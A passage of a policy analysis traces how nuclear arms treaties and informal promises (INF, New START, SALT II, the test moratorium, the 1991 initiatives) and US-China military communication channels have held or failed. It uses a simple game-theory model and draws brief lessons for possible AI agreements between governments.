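Washington had now used the exit clause that Laird and Packard valued 30 years earlier. Its new defences were aimed mainly at other countries, but Russia responded the day after the treaty ended by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) still listed American missile defence among the main reasons for Russia's suspension of New START.

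### The INF Treaty, 2019

In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Either test might have been legal alone, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, several years before the tests.

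Russia replied that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. It also complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. After more than four years of argument, the United States gave notice on 1 February 2019 that it would withdraw. Both sides suspended the treaty at once, and it ended on 2 August.

The United States gave Russia's 9M729 missile as its reason for leaving, and its NATO allies accepted that Russia had broken the treaty. Many analysts think China mattered at least as much. China was not bound by the treaty, and Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles would have been prohibited under it. Trump named both countries when he announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave. The United States tested a missile of the banned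 type within three weeks of the treaty's end, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, within reach of China. Russia's violation made withdrawal easy to defend, but it probably wasn't enough by itself to cause it, because Obama had faced the same violation and stayed in the treaty.

Moscow had a similar complaint about third countries. Putin said in 2007 that several of Russia's neighbours were acquiring missiles that Russia could not have. That may help explain why Russia developed the 9M729, although the missile also threatened NATO.

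### New START, 2020–2026

The two countries agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 and extended the treaty in February 2021 for the full five years. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in an international law journal, reports that Russia "temporarily" exempted all its facilities from inspection in August 2022, after the United States had asked to resume inspections. The United States replied that the exemption clause was for specific problems at specific sites. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative body four days before it was due to start.

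On 21 February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. His government claimed that the United States was in material breach of the treaty and that circumstances had fundamentally changed. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) describes Russia's complaints. Russia had argued for years that it could not confirm that 56 American submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers had lost their nuclear role. It said that sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel. It also called American requests to visit its bases cynical when Ukraine was attacking some of them with what Moscow said was American help.

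The United States rejected each complaint and called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid. The treaty had no clause on suspension. General treaty law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but normally not if the change results from that state's own breach of an obligation to the other party. This weakens Russia's argument, because much of what Russia complained about was a response to its invasion of Ukraine.

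Analysts saw the war as the real cause of the suspension. Heather Williams, whom Bugos quotes, thought Russia had tried and failed to use the treaty as leverage to end American support for Ukraine. Nixon had tried the same kind of linkage over Vietnam, also without success. Andrey Baklitskiy called the suspension a political decision that reflected bad relations. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, said the United States would discuss strategic weapons whatever else was happening, although it had broken off a separate dialogue on the subject after the invasion.

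Washington responded to Russia's breach of New START by giving Russia less information. In March 2023, it stopped sharing detailed data, and in June it stopped sending daily notices. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) defended these steps as lawful countermeasures. But both governments said they would respect the treaty's main limits.

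Russia mostly seems to have kept to the treaty's caps. In January 2025, the U.S. State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty as a whole. A year later, the department estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the caps, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Such estimates became less certain the longer the two sides went without inspections.

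The treaty could not be extended again, so keeping its limits after 5 February 2026 required a new decision. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them voluntarily for another year if Washington did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, an ABC News report. He never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, he described it as "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated" and called for a new one, in a post quoted in NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

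The administration's main argument was about China. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, divided American, Russian and Chinese nuclear forces into six blocks, one long-range and one shorter-range for each country, and New START covered two of them. The argument has some force, but it does not explain why Trump turned down Putin's offer of a one-year pause, which would have left him free to seek a broader treaty. Charles Richard, a former commander of American nuclear forces, opposed the offer at a Senate hearing that week, while Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, supported it.

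### Which causes recur

The table rates five possible causes in each case. The ratings are matters of judgement.

| Treaty and end | New technology | Unbound third power | Doubts about compliance | Domestic opposition | Wider political rupture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1936 | Minor | Minor | Minor: overweight Japanese cruisers | Strong: Japanese naval officers | Strong: Manchuria and the League |
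| ABM Treaty, 2002 | Strong: interceptors, and the spread of missiles | Strong: North Korea, Iran, Iraq | Absent by 2001 | Strong: Republicans | Absent |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | Some: new cruise missiles and launchers that fitted the old definitions badly | Strong: China | Strong: the 9M729 | Some, in both capitals | Some: Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 |
| New START, 2026 | Some: missile defence, and new Russian weapons outside the limits | Strong at expiry: China | Strong on inspections, weak on numbers | Some: American opponents of further limits | Strong: the war in Ukraine |

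Domestic opposition appears in all four cases, and a third power not bound by the treaty was important in the three nuclear ones. But the table includes only treaties that ended, so the table alone cannot show how often treaties survive the same pressures.

The earlier years of these treaties help with that problem, because they show that none of the five causes was enough by itself to end a treaty quickly. The ABM Treaty survived Krasnoyarsk, and it lasted 19 years after Reagan announced his missile defence programme. The INF Treaty lasted five years after the public accusation against Russia, and much longer while China's missile force grew. Japan stayed in the naval treaties for three years after it invaded Manchuria. New START stayed in force after Russia seized Crimea, and its limits apparently held for most of the first four years of the war in Ukraine.

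In three of the four cases, the treaty ended after its opponents gained control of the decision in one country: Japanese naval hardliners in 1933 and 1934, the Bush administration in 2001, and the Trump administration in 2018. This is partly true by definition, because someone always has to decide to leave. But it does mean that outside changes, such as a new missile in a third country, mattered most when they gave those opponents a good argument. New START fits this pattern less well, because Putin had agreed to extend it two years before he suspended it, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in between.

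Limits on numbers seem more vulnerable to these pressures than rules of procedure. A ceiling on missiles loses value when a third country builds them freely, but advance notice of a missile test is useful however many countries have missiles. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. An AI understanding that capped model capabilities would face new technology and competitors outside the agreement from the start. A duty to report serious accidents would depend much less on what other countries were building, though both governments would still have to want it.

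### Nuclear arms control after New START

Moscow first announced that both sides were free to choose their next steps. A week later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did not exceed them, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). The United States made no such promise. Axios had reported that the two governments were close to an informal deal, but RFE/RL's *No 'Gentleman's Agreement' Between US, Russia On Expired Nuclear Treaty* reports that Yeaw denied on 17 February that any deal existed and said Washington was no longer bound.

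Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. The item calls them ICBMs, which are land-based, so its details may be unreliable. If the report is right, Washington has started to use its new freedom. More missiles would not necessarily mean more warheads than New START allowed, but Russia would find that hard to check without inspections or exchanges of data. That matters because Lavrov's promise depends on what the United States does.

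On the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Talks on a replacement treaty did not follow. In late September, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

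Governments still disagree over who should take part. The United States wants China in the next treaty, but China has refused. Russia's ambassador in Geneva said in February that Russia would join multilateral talks if Britain and France did too, according to CNA's *US calls for new multilateral arms control agreement* (2026). Each demand makes some sense, but meeting both would expand the talks from two countries to five, with very different arsenals.

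Changes in American nuclear planning might make a race in long-range weapons less likely. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), a Pentagon review would give less weight to destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used, a mission that has long justified building more weapons. It would put more emphasis on shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START never limited, for use in regional wars.

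On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen. Their short statement, printed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It contained no limits, steps or timetable, although Trump had said his goal was denuclearisation. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

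The leaders also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement on nuclear war. The same three countries, with Britain and France, had endorsed it in January 2022. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine, and by September it was threatening to use nuclear weapons.

Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. This is a possible sign of movement, but an omission from one speech is weak evidence of a new policy. China still has much less reason than the others to accept limits, because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said in AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* that the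 meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

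## Can promises without a treaty hold?

The Shenzhen declaration has no legal force, and Putin's offer to keep New START's limits for another year would have had none either. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. Treaties are more believable than informal promises because countries stake more of their reputation on keeping them. In Lipson's account, governments accept the weaker commitment because they want to agree quickly or quietly, avoid a fight over ratification, or stay free to change or drop the terms.

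The Cuban missile crisis ended partly through an unwritten promise. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told Soviet Ambassador Dobrynin that the American missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months if Moscow kept quiet about it. When Khrushchev tried to confirm this in a letter, Robert Kennedy gave the letter back. The missiles had left Turkey by the end of April 1963. A treaty would have taken months, and even a public statement might have split NATO, because Turkey wanted to keep the missiles. The secrecy mostly hurt Khrushchev, who could not say what he had gained and seemed simply to have backed down.

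The legal scholar Andrew Guzman finds it puzzling that states often weaken their own promises by avoiding binding law or leaving out monitoring. He attributes this to the consequences of a breach. A company that breaks a contract usually pays damages to the injured company. A state that breaks a treaty loses some of its reputation, but the other state gains nothing from that loss. If two governments think one of them may later have to break a promise, both can therefore prefer a weaker promise.

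These explanations are plausible, but Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of Lipson's ideas. Three nuclear cases give some sense of how well informal promises hold, though they do not replace such a test.

### The test moratorium, 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. Only days earlier it had finished its largest series of tests so far, according to a history of American testing archived by ICAAD, a human rights group. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of test ban talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States then ran a hurried series in Nevada from 12 September to 30 October, the day before the talks opened.

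The Soviet Union had also resumed testing that autumn, and it continued for a few days after the talks began. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* of 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) said that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would refrain from testing for the time being. The Soviet tests stopped, and neither country set off another known nuclear explosion for 34 months.

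The promises weakened as the moratorium went on. In August 1959 the United States extended its pledge to the end of the year, Britain did the same, and the Soviet Union said it would not test until somebody else did, as Time magazine reported. In December Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. For its last 20 months, the moratorium depended on a conditional Soviet pledge and on American restraint that the United States no longer promised to continue.

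With no agreed text, each side could interpret the testing halt for itself. France began testing in February 1960, and Moscow later pointed out that France was an American ally in NATO. At Los Alamos, American scientists carried out about 35 experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower's government decided that these did not count as tests and kept them secret.

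Both leaders were under pressure to resume testing. Burr and Montford (2003), who edited the National Security Archive's documents on the test ban, describe efforts to persuade Eisenhower and Kennedy to allow tests of small battlefield weapons. Kennedy had pledged not to resume testing in the air, and to try diplomacy before resuming underground, but he was considering whether to resume when Khrushchev acted. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for tests that autumn. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 31 August and exploded the first device the next day. By early November it had tested more than 50 devices, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded.

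The damage to Moscow's reputation did not stop Khrushchev. Leaders of non-aligned countries were meeting in Belgrade that week, and even the cautious ones criticised him. Time magazine concluded that he had expected this and did not care. Breaking an informal promise mainly risks a leader's reputation, so the promise did little to restrain Khrushchev, who had decided during the Berlin crisis that looking dangerous was more useful than looking reliable.

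The United States answered with underground tests two weeks later. It was not ready to begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962, because it had let its preparations lapse while the Soviet Union prepared in secret.

### SALT II, 1979–1986

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981. Of these, no more than 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with multiple warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, which it never held. Later in 1980 he said the United States would keep to the terms if the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, as FAS recounts.

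Reagan had opposed the SALT II treaty as a candidate, but in May 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as Moscow showed equal restraint. His promise also covered the SALT I Interim Agreement, which had expired in 1977. The United States then gave up weapons to stay within the limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*, the Navy dismantled ageing Poseidon submarines as the Air Force fitted more B-52 bombers with cruise missiles. In 1985 Reagan had another Poseidon submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, dismantled to make room for a new Trident.

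By Reagan's account, the Soviet Union kept some of the treaty's limits and broke others. In a statement of 27 May 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986), he accused it of serious violations, but he also said that its forces had grown to "within a few launchers" of the treaty's two ceilings on missiles with multiple warheads, which means it had stayed under them. Soviet missile warheads had still increased from about 7,000 to more than 9,000, which the treaty permitted.

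The overall total was in dispute. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* claimed that the Soviet total was at least 250 above the 2,250 ceiling. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when it signed, and it would have had to scrap the excess if the treaty had been in force. The two governments had never settled whether a promise to respect an unratified treaty included that duty.

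Reagan's other main complaints concerned the SS-25 missile and coded test signals. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. Moscow had already declared another missile as its new type, and called the SS-25 a permitted improvement of an old one. The treaty also banned coding test data when this impeded verification. Soviet officials asked which data the Americans needed, but Washington would not say, because the answer would have revealed what its listening posts could pick up.

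In the same statement, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. The country stayed within them for six more months because the Navy was retiring two old Poseidon submarines whose reactor cores were spent. Reagan said refueling them was not worth the cost. In the autumn, two identical submarines came due for overhaul, and his advisers unanimously recommended keeping them. Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1986) set out how to complete the 131st bomber with cruise missiles, which would break the 1,320 limit, and recommended letting the Pentagon announce it so that it would not look like a new decision. The bomber landed at its Texas base on 28 November.

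The United States had by then observed SALT II's limits for more than seven years, although the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985. Reagan abandoned the limits without invoking a withdrawal clause, waiting out a notice period or seeking a vote in Congress. But he promised not to deploy more strategic launchers and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. Moscow said in December 1986 that it would keep to the old limits for the time being, and neither side rushed to build more weapons.

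### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–1992

On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service. It would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. A failed coup in Moscow the month before had raised the question of who would control the Soviet Union's thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, many of them outside Russia.

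Bush said he would take these steps whatever Moscow did, and invited Gorbachev to follow. Koch explains in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that only two parts of the plan required a Soviet response: a proposal for talks and one for a formal agreement, which became START II. Washington told its close allies and the Soviet Union about the plan only hours before the speech. Bush asked foreign leaders for their reactions, but had no time to consult them in detail.

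Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a similar list, and added nuclear mines and the warheads of air defence missiles. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin accepted these commitments for Russia and went further, promising, for example, to eliminate half of the short-range nuclear weapons carried by aircraft. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest nuclear reductions up to that time.

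The first exchange of promises on short-range weapons took eight days, whereas START I, which the two countries had signed that July, took nine years to negotiate. A treaty would almost certainly have come too late, since the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. By May 1992 Russia had withdrawn the short-range weapons from the other former Soviet republics to its own territory.

The speed made the promises hard to verify later. They came in speeches, and nobody defined precisely what it meant to "eliminate" a warhead or withdraw it to central storage. There were no inspections or exchanges of data. Moscow says it has cut these weapons by 75 percent and stored the rest, but it has never published the number it started from, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

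In 2020 the U.S. State Department concluded that Russia was not keeping all its promises. The clearest problem was with its promise to eliminate nuclear warheads for the ground forces, because Russia was equipping its missile brigades with the Iskander, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The department still thought Russia had probably made the overall cuts it claimed. The Russian general Yevgeny Buzhinskiy had told American officials in 2005 that he could not say whether Russia would carry out every pledge. The two governments had not discussed the matter seriously since the mid-2000s.

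Two years later the department found Russia in compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, although no inspector had visited a Russian warhead store in the meantime. The U.S. State Department (2023) referred readers to a separate report to the Senate, and its 2024 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2024), has no chapter on the subject. The omission does not settle the doubt, because the 2024 report leaves out cases in which the department has no information suggesting a concern and puts some findings in secret annexes.

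Both countries have since moved away from parts of the bargain. In June 2023 Putin said that Russia had sent its first nuclear warheads to Belarus, although Moscow had claimed in 2018 to keep all its short-range warheads in storage on Russian territory. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, and deploying it would reverse one of Bush's steps. Neither government has to give notice before abandoning a promise.

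### How a promise can enforce itself

No court or inspector enforced any of these promises. A country that kept one did so because it wanted to or because it feared the other side's response. Game theorists study the second reason with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the two sides face the same temptation to cheat in every round.

Suppose a country gets *T* in a period when it cheats alone, *R* when both sides comply, and *P* when both cheat, where *T* > *R* > *P*. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of gain next period. A government that doubts it will still be in power has a low *d*. Suppose also that the other side takes *k* periods to discover cheating and then cheats permanently in response.

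A country that always complies gets *R* in every period, which is worth

R / (1 − d)

A country that cheats gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* in every later one, which is worth

[T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k] / (1 − d)

Complying pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) gives

R ≥ T − d^k × (T − P)

and rearranging gives

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Suppose *T* is 5, *R* is 3, *P* is 1 and *d* is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 2/4, or 0.5. Complying is worth 30 in total. With a lag of six periods, *d^k* is 0.53 and cheating is worth 28.7, so complying is better. With a lag of seven, *d^k* falls to 0.48 and cheating is worth 30.9, so cheating is better.

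The longest lag that the promise can survive changes quickly with the other numbers.

| Change to the example | Threshold for d^k | Longest lag at which complying pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Cheating alone pays 9 instead of 5 | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| Mutual cheating pays 2 instead of 1 | 0.67 | 3 periods |
| *d* is 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 0.50 | 3 periods |

This condition does not require a legally binding treaty, so an informal promise can hold if the other side can detect cheating quickly and the gain from cheating is modest. A treaty could still help by making a breach more damaging to the side that commits it, which lowers *T*, or by providing inspections that shorten *k*. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two sides that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat.

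The lag in the formula has to include the time needed to respond as well as to detect. Detection was easy in 1961, because Moscow announced its decision to resume nuclear testing and American instruments could pick up the explosions. But the United States took nearly eight months to begin its own large atmospheric test series. If it had kept a test site ready, Khrushchev would have gained less by moving first.

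SALT II fits the model fairly well. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and building enough new ones to matter took years, so the other side had time to respond. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives fit it badly, because warheads in storage are nearly invisible and a violation could go undetected indefinitely. If both countries had been strongly tempted to keep all these weapons, the promises should have failed from the start. Thousands of weapons did leave service, which suggests the two governments mostly preferred to be rid of them anyway.

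### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a country never mistakes compliance for cheating. In practice the evidence is often ambiguous, and a government that permanently ended cooperation over any suspected violation would soon do so by mistake. Milder responses avoid this but deter cheating less. Reagan's response to suspected SALT II violations was much milder than the model's punishment. He accused Moscow of violations in 1984 and 1985 but still had the *Sam Rayburn* dismantled.

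The model also treats each country as one player with fixed preferences, although governments change. A new leader may value the payoffs differently and feel little loyalty to a predecessor's promise. The record is mixed. The SALT II limits survived a change of president in Washington and three changes of leader in Moscow, and the moratorium continued under Kennedy. Bush's promises to Gorbachev outlasted the Soviet Union, mainly because Yeltsin wanted to keep them.

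For AI, the model's most serious omission is a gain that nobody can reverse. Punishment works in the model because the cheater's payoff falls to *P* once the other side responds. Suppose instead that *k* periods of secret work give the cheater a permanent advantage worth more than *R*. Cheating then yields more than complying both before and after discovery, so it is the better choice at every value of *d*. An earlier warning would help only if it came before the advantage was secure. No nuclear test in 1961 could have given the Soviet Union an advantage of that kind. Some people think a lead in AI could provide one, and to the extent a government believes them, the other side's threat to stop cooperating will not restrain it.

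### Did the promises change what governments did?

A government may promise to do what it already planned to do, in which case it keeps the promise but the promise has not changed its behavior. A simple count of kept promises is therefore misleading. Treaties have this selection problem too, but it is probably worse for informal promises, because a government can make one quickly when it fits its plans and drop it when it no longer does.

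All three cases show signs of this. Each power stopped testing in 1958 soon after a large series of tests, when its laboratories had plenty of results to study. When the United States signed SALT II, it had 550 land-based launchers for missiles with multiple warheads and planned no more, so the treaty's limit of 820 did not require it to change its plans. Bush was willing to make most of his cuts alone. The American halt to nuclear testing that began in 1992 looks similar. The State Department reported in 2024 that the heads of the weapons laboratories had concluded every year for more than two decades that there was no current need to test.

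A better test is whether governments kept their promises when that meant giving up something they still wanted. In a few cases they did. American and Soviet weapons scientists had new designs to try well before September 1961, but their leaders made them wait. Without the SALT limits, the Navy would have had little reason to dismantle the *Sam Rayburn* when it did. The promises therefore seem to have had some effect, at least for a while.

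These promises also tended to fail when keeping them meant giving up the most. The Soviet Union resumed testing when it had powerful new weapons to try and a crisis in which to display them. The United States left SALT II when staying would have meant giving up submarines it wanted to keep. Russia moved its short-range warheads into fewer storage sites and probably made the overall cuts it claimed. But it apparently kept warheads for its army's missiles once it came to see them as a counterweight to NATO's stronger conventional forces. The 2015 US-China understanding on commercial hacking raises the same question of whether a promise changed what a government did or only described what it already planned to do.

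Informal promises clearly helped in 1991, when both governments wanted roughly the same thing and the Soviet Union would have collapsed before they could negotiate a treaty. They also kept the SALT II limits in place after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made Senate approval hopeless. They worked least well when one side's interests changed, or when the two sides needed to resolve a doubt years later and had no agreed definitions to refer to.

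An informal promise can still be precise. The Senate never approved SALT II, but the two governments had a detailed text, rules for counting missiles, and the Standing Consultative Commission for raising complaints. These did not resolve the dispute over the SS-25, but each side knew which rule was at issue. The speeches of 1991 and 1992 gave American officials no such rules for judging Russia's conduct, and they relied mainly on US intelligence to assess it. Washington and Beijing could write down equally precise terms for AI incidents, such as what counts as one and how soon to report it, without a Senate vote.

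## How have earlier US-China security understandings fared?

Since 1998 the United States and China have agreed on regular talks about safety at sea, a telephone link between their defence ministries, rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and a promise about commercial hacking. None of these narrow understandings needed a Senate vote. Most still formally exist, but China has often stopped using them when tension was highest.

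### The maritime agreement and the EP-3 collision

In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers and their escorts to the area. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific during the later part of the crisis, later told a Chinese officer that he remembered wishing he had the officer's telephone number.

In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). The full text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, working groups of experts, and special meetings if both sides want them. Both sides must approve the agenda, and either can end the agreement with three months' notice.

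The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) contains no rules for ships or aircraft and no duty to communicate in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking". Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, said Washington would have called it an incidents at sea agreement but wanted to avoid the Cold War overtones. The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, however, set out what captains and pilots could not do.

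On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan, where China detained its 24 crew members for 11 days. China said the EP-3 had suddenly turned into the fighter. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) concludes that Wang had apparently misjudged a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the Americans. In the months before the collision, US officials had protested about dangerous flying by Chinese pilots.

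American officials struggled to reach anyone in Beijing. Prueher, by then ambassador to China, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* that the foreign ministry was not taking the embassy's calls that morning. The ministry took 12 hours to answer, according to War on the Rocks. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* says President Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin without success. The two governments had set up a hotline between their presidents less than three years earlier. The American defence attaché first saw the crew at around midnight on 3 April.

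Jiang demanded that the United States accept full responsibility and stop its reconnaissance flights along China's coast. In *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*, Prueher (2001) told the Chinese foreign minister that Americans were "very sorry" for the loss of the Chinese pilot. The EP-3's crew then went home, and the United States resumed the flights in May.

The MMCA did little to end the standoff. The Pentagon suggested it as a possible basis for discussing the collision, but diplomats negotiated the crew's release. A year later the two militaries held their annual meeting in Shanghai, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) described a "professional and cooperative atmosphere".

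The talks have not settled the underlying dispute. At a meeting in Honolulu in October 2010, the Americans complained about unsafe conduct by Chinese ships and aircraft. The Chinese officers replied that American operations created all the risk and that any future collision would therefore be the fault of the United States.

China has also skipped meetings held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). It refused to hold the one planned for October 2007 after the United States moved to sell arms to Taiwan, and in December 2020 its officers missed an online session after a dispute over the agenda. But the agreement still operates, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that a working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026. The MMCA has probably lasted 28 years because it requires so little of either side.

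### The defence telephone link

The United States formally proposed a military hotline in February 2004, and four years later China signed an agreement to set it up. American officers first used it in May 2008, to discuss two US transport planes carrying relief supplies after the Sichuan earthquake.

The link is a procedure for arranging a call. One government requests a secure call or videoconference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond under the agreement, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The officials can talk sooner if both sides want to. David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for their holiday greetings. On sensitive subjects, they said they would check with their leaders, and then nothing happened.

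In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, in the South China Sea. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said he had not used the telephone link between the two militaries. Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy, told Fortune that a call to the Chinese side "just rang". Officials from the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. The Obama administration then tried to make calls more routine, and in the spring of 2013 the top American and Chinese officers spoke twice.

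Routine calls did not help on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The South China Morning Post reported that the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks (The Washington Times, 2023).

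The call might have achieved less than the Pentagon hoped. China's defence minister mainly deals with foreign militaries and does not command forces, so Wei could not have given orders as Austin could. The balloon was also already in the sea. The refusal had no dangerous consequences, but it showed that Beijing was willing to treat answering an emergency line as optional.

### The 2014 memoranda

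At a summit in Beijing in November 2014, Obama and Xi announced two memoranda on military confidence-building measures. The first covered notice of major military activities. The second set out rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, mostly by referring to existing international rules. It gave officers in the MMCA talks something specific to review. The two sides added rules for encounters between aircraft in September 2015.

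The second memorandum set out how pilots should behave during an encounter but left open whether the American patrols were lawful. China claims the right to regulate foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States says that any country's forces may operate beyond 12 nautical miles.

In 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur*. In October 2023, the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. After Xi and Biden met in California the next month, American officials reported far fewer dangerous intercepts. The written rules had not changed, so the improvement probably came from new instructions to Chinese pilots. China's military seems able to follow the rules when its leaders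 want it to.

The United States also wanted the first memorandum to cover missile launches, but the two governments have never announced such an addition. China did tell the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

### Talks that stopped over Taiwan

China has linked military contacts to other disputes, much as Nixon tried to do with the arms talks. It suspended some contacts after American arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010. On 5 August 2022, two days after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi left Taiwan, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and the MMCA meetings. Xi and Biden agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, and the MMCA talks resumed in April 2024 after a 20-month break.

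In 2006, Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed to start a nuclear dialogue, but the commander of China's missile forces then declined to visit the United States. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China chose not to follow up. According to the Arms Control Association, it cited American arms transfers to Taiwan.

The United States has broken off contact as well. It suspended military exchanges after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, limited them after the EP-3 collision, and cancelled a visit to Beijing by its secretary of state over the balloon. China has cut contacts more often, though. American officials usually want the talks more, so China gives up little by stopping them. Brezhnev had more to lose by cancelling the Moscow summit in 1972, and he went ahead with it.

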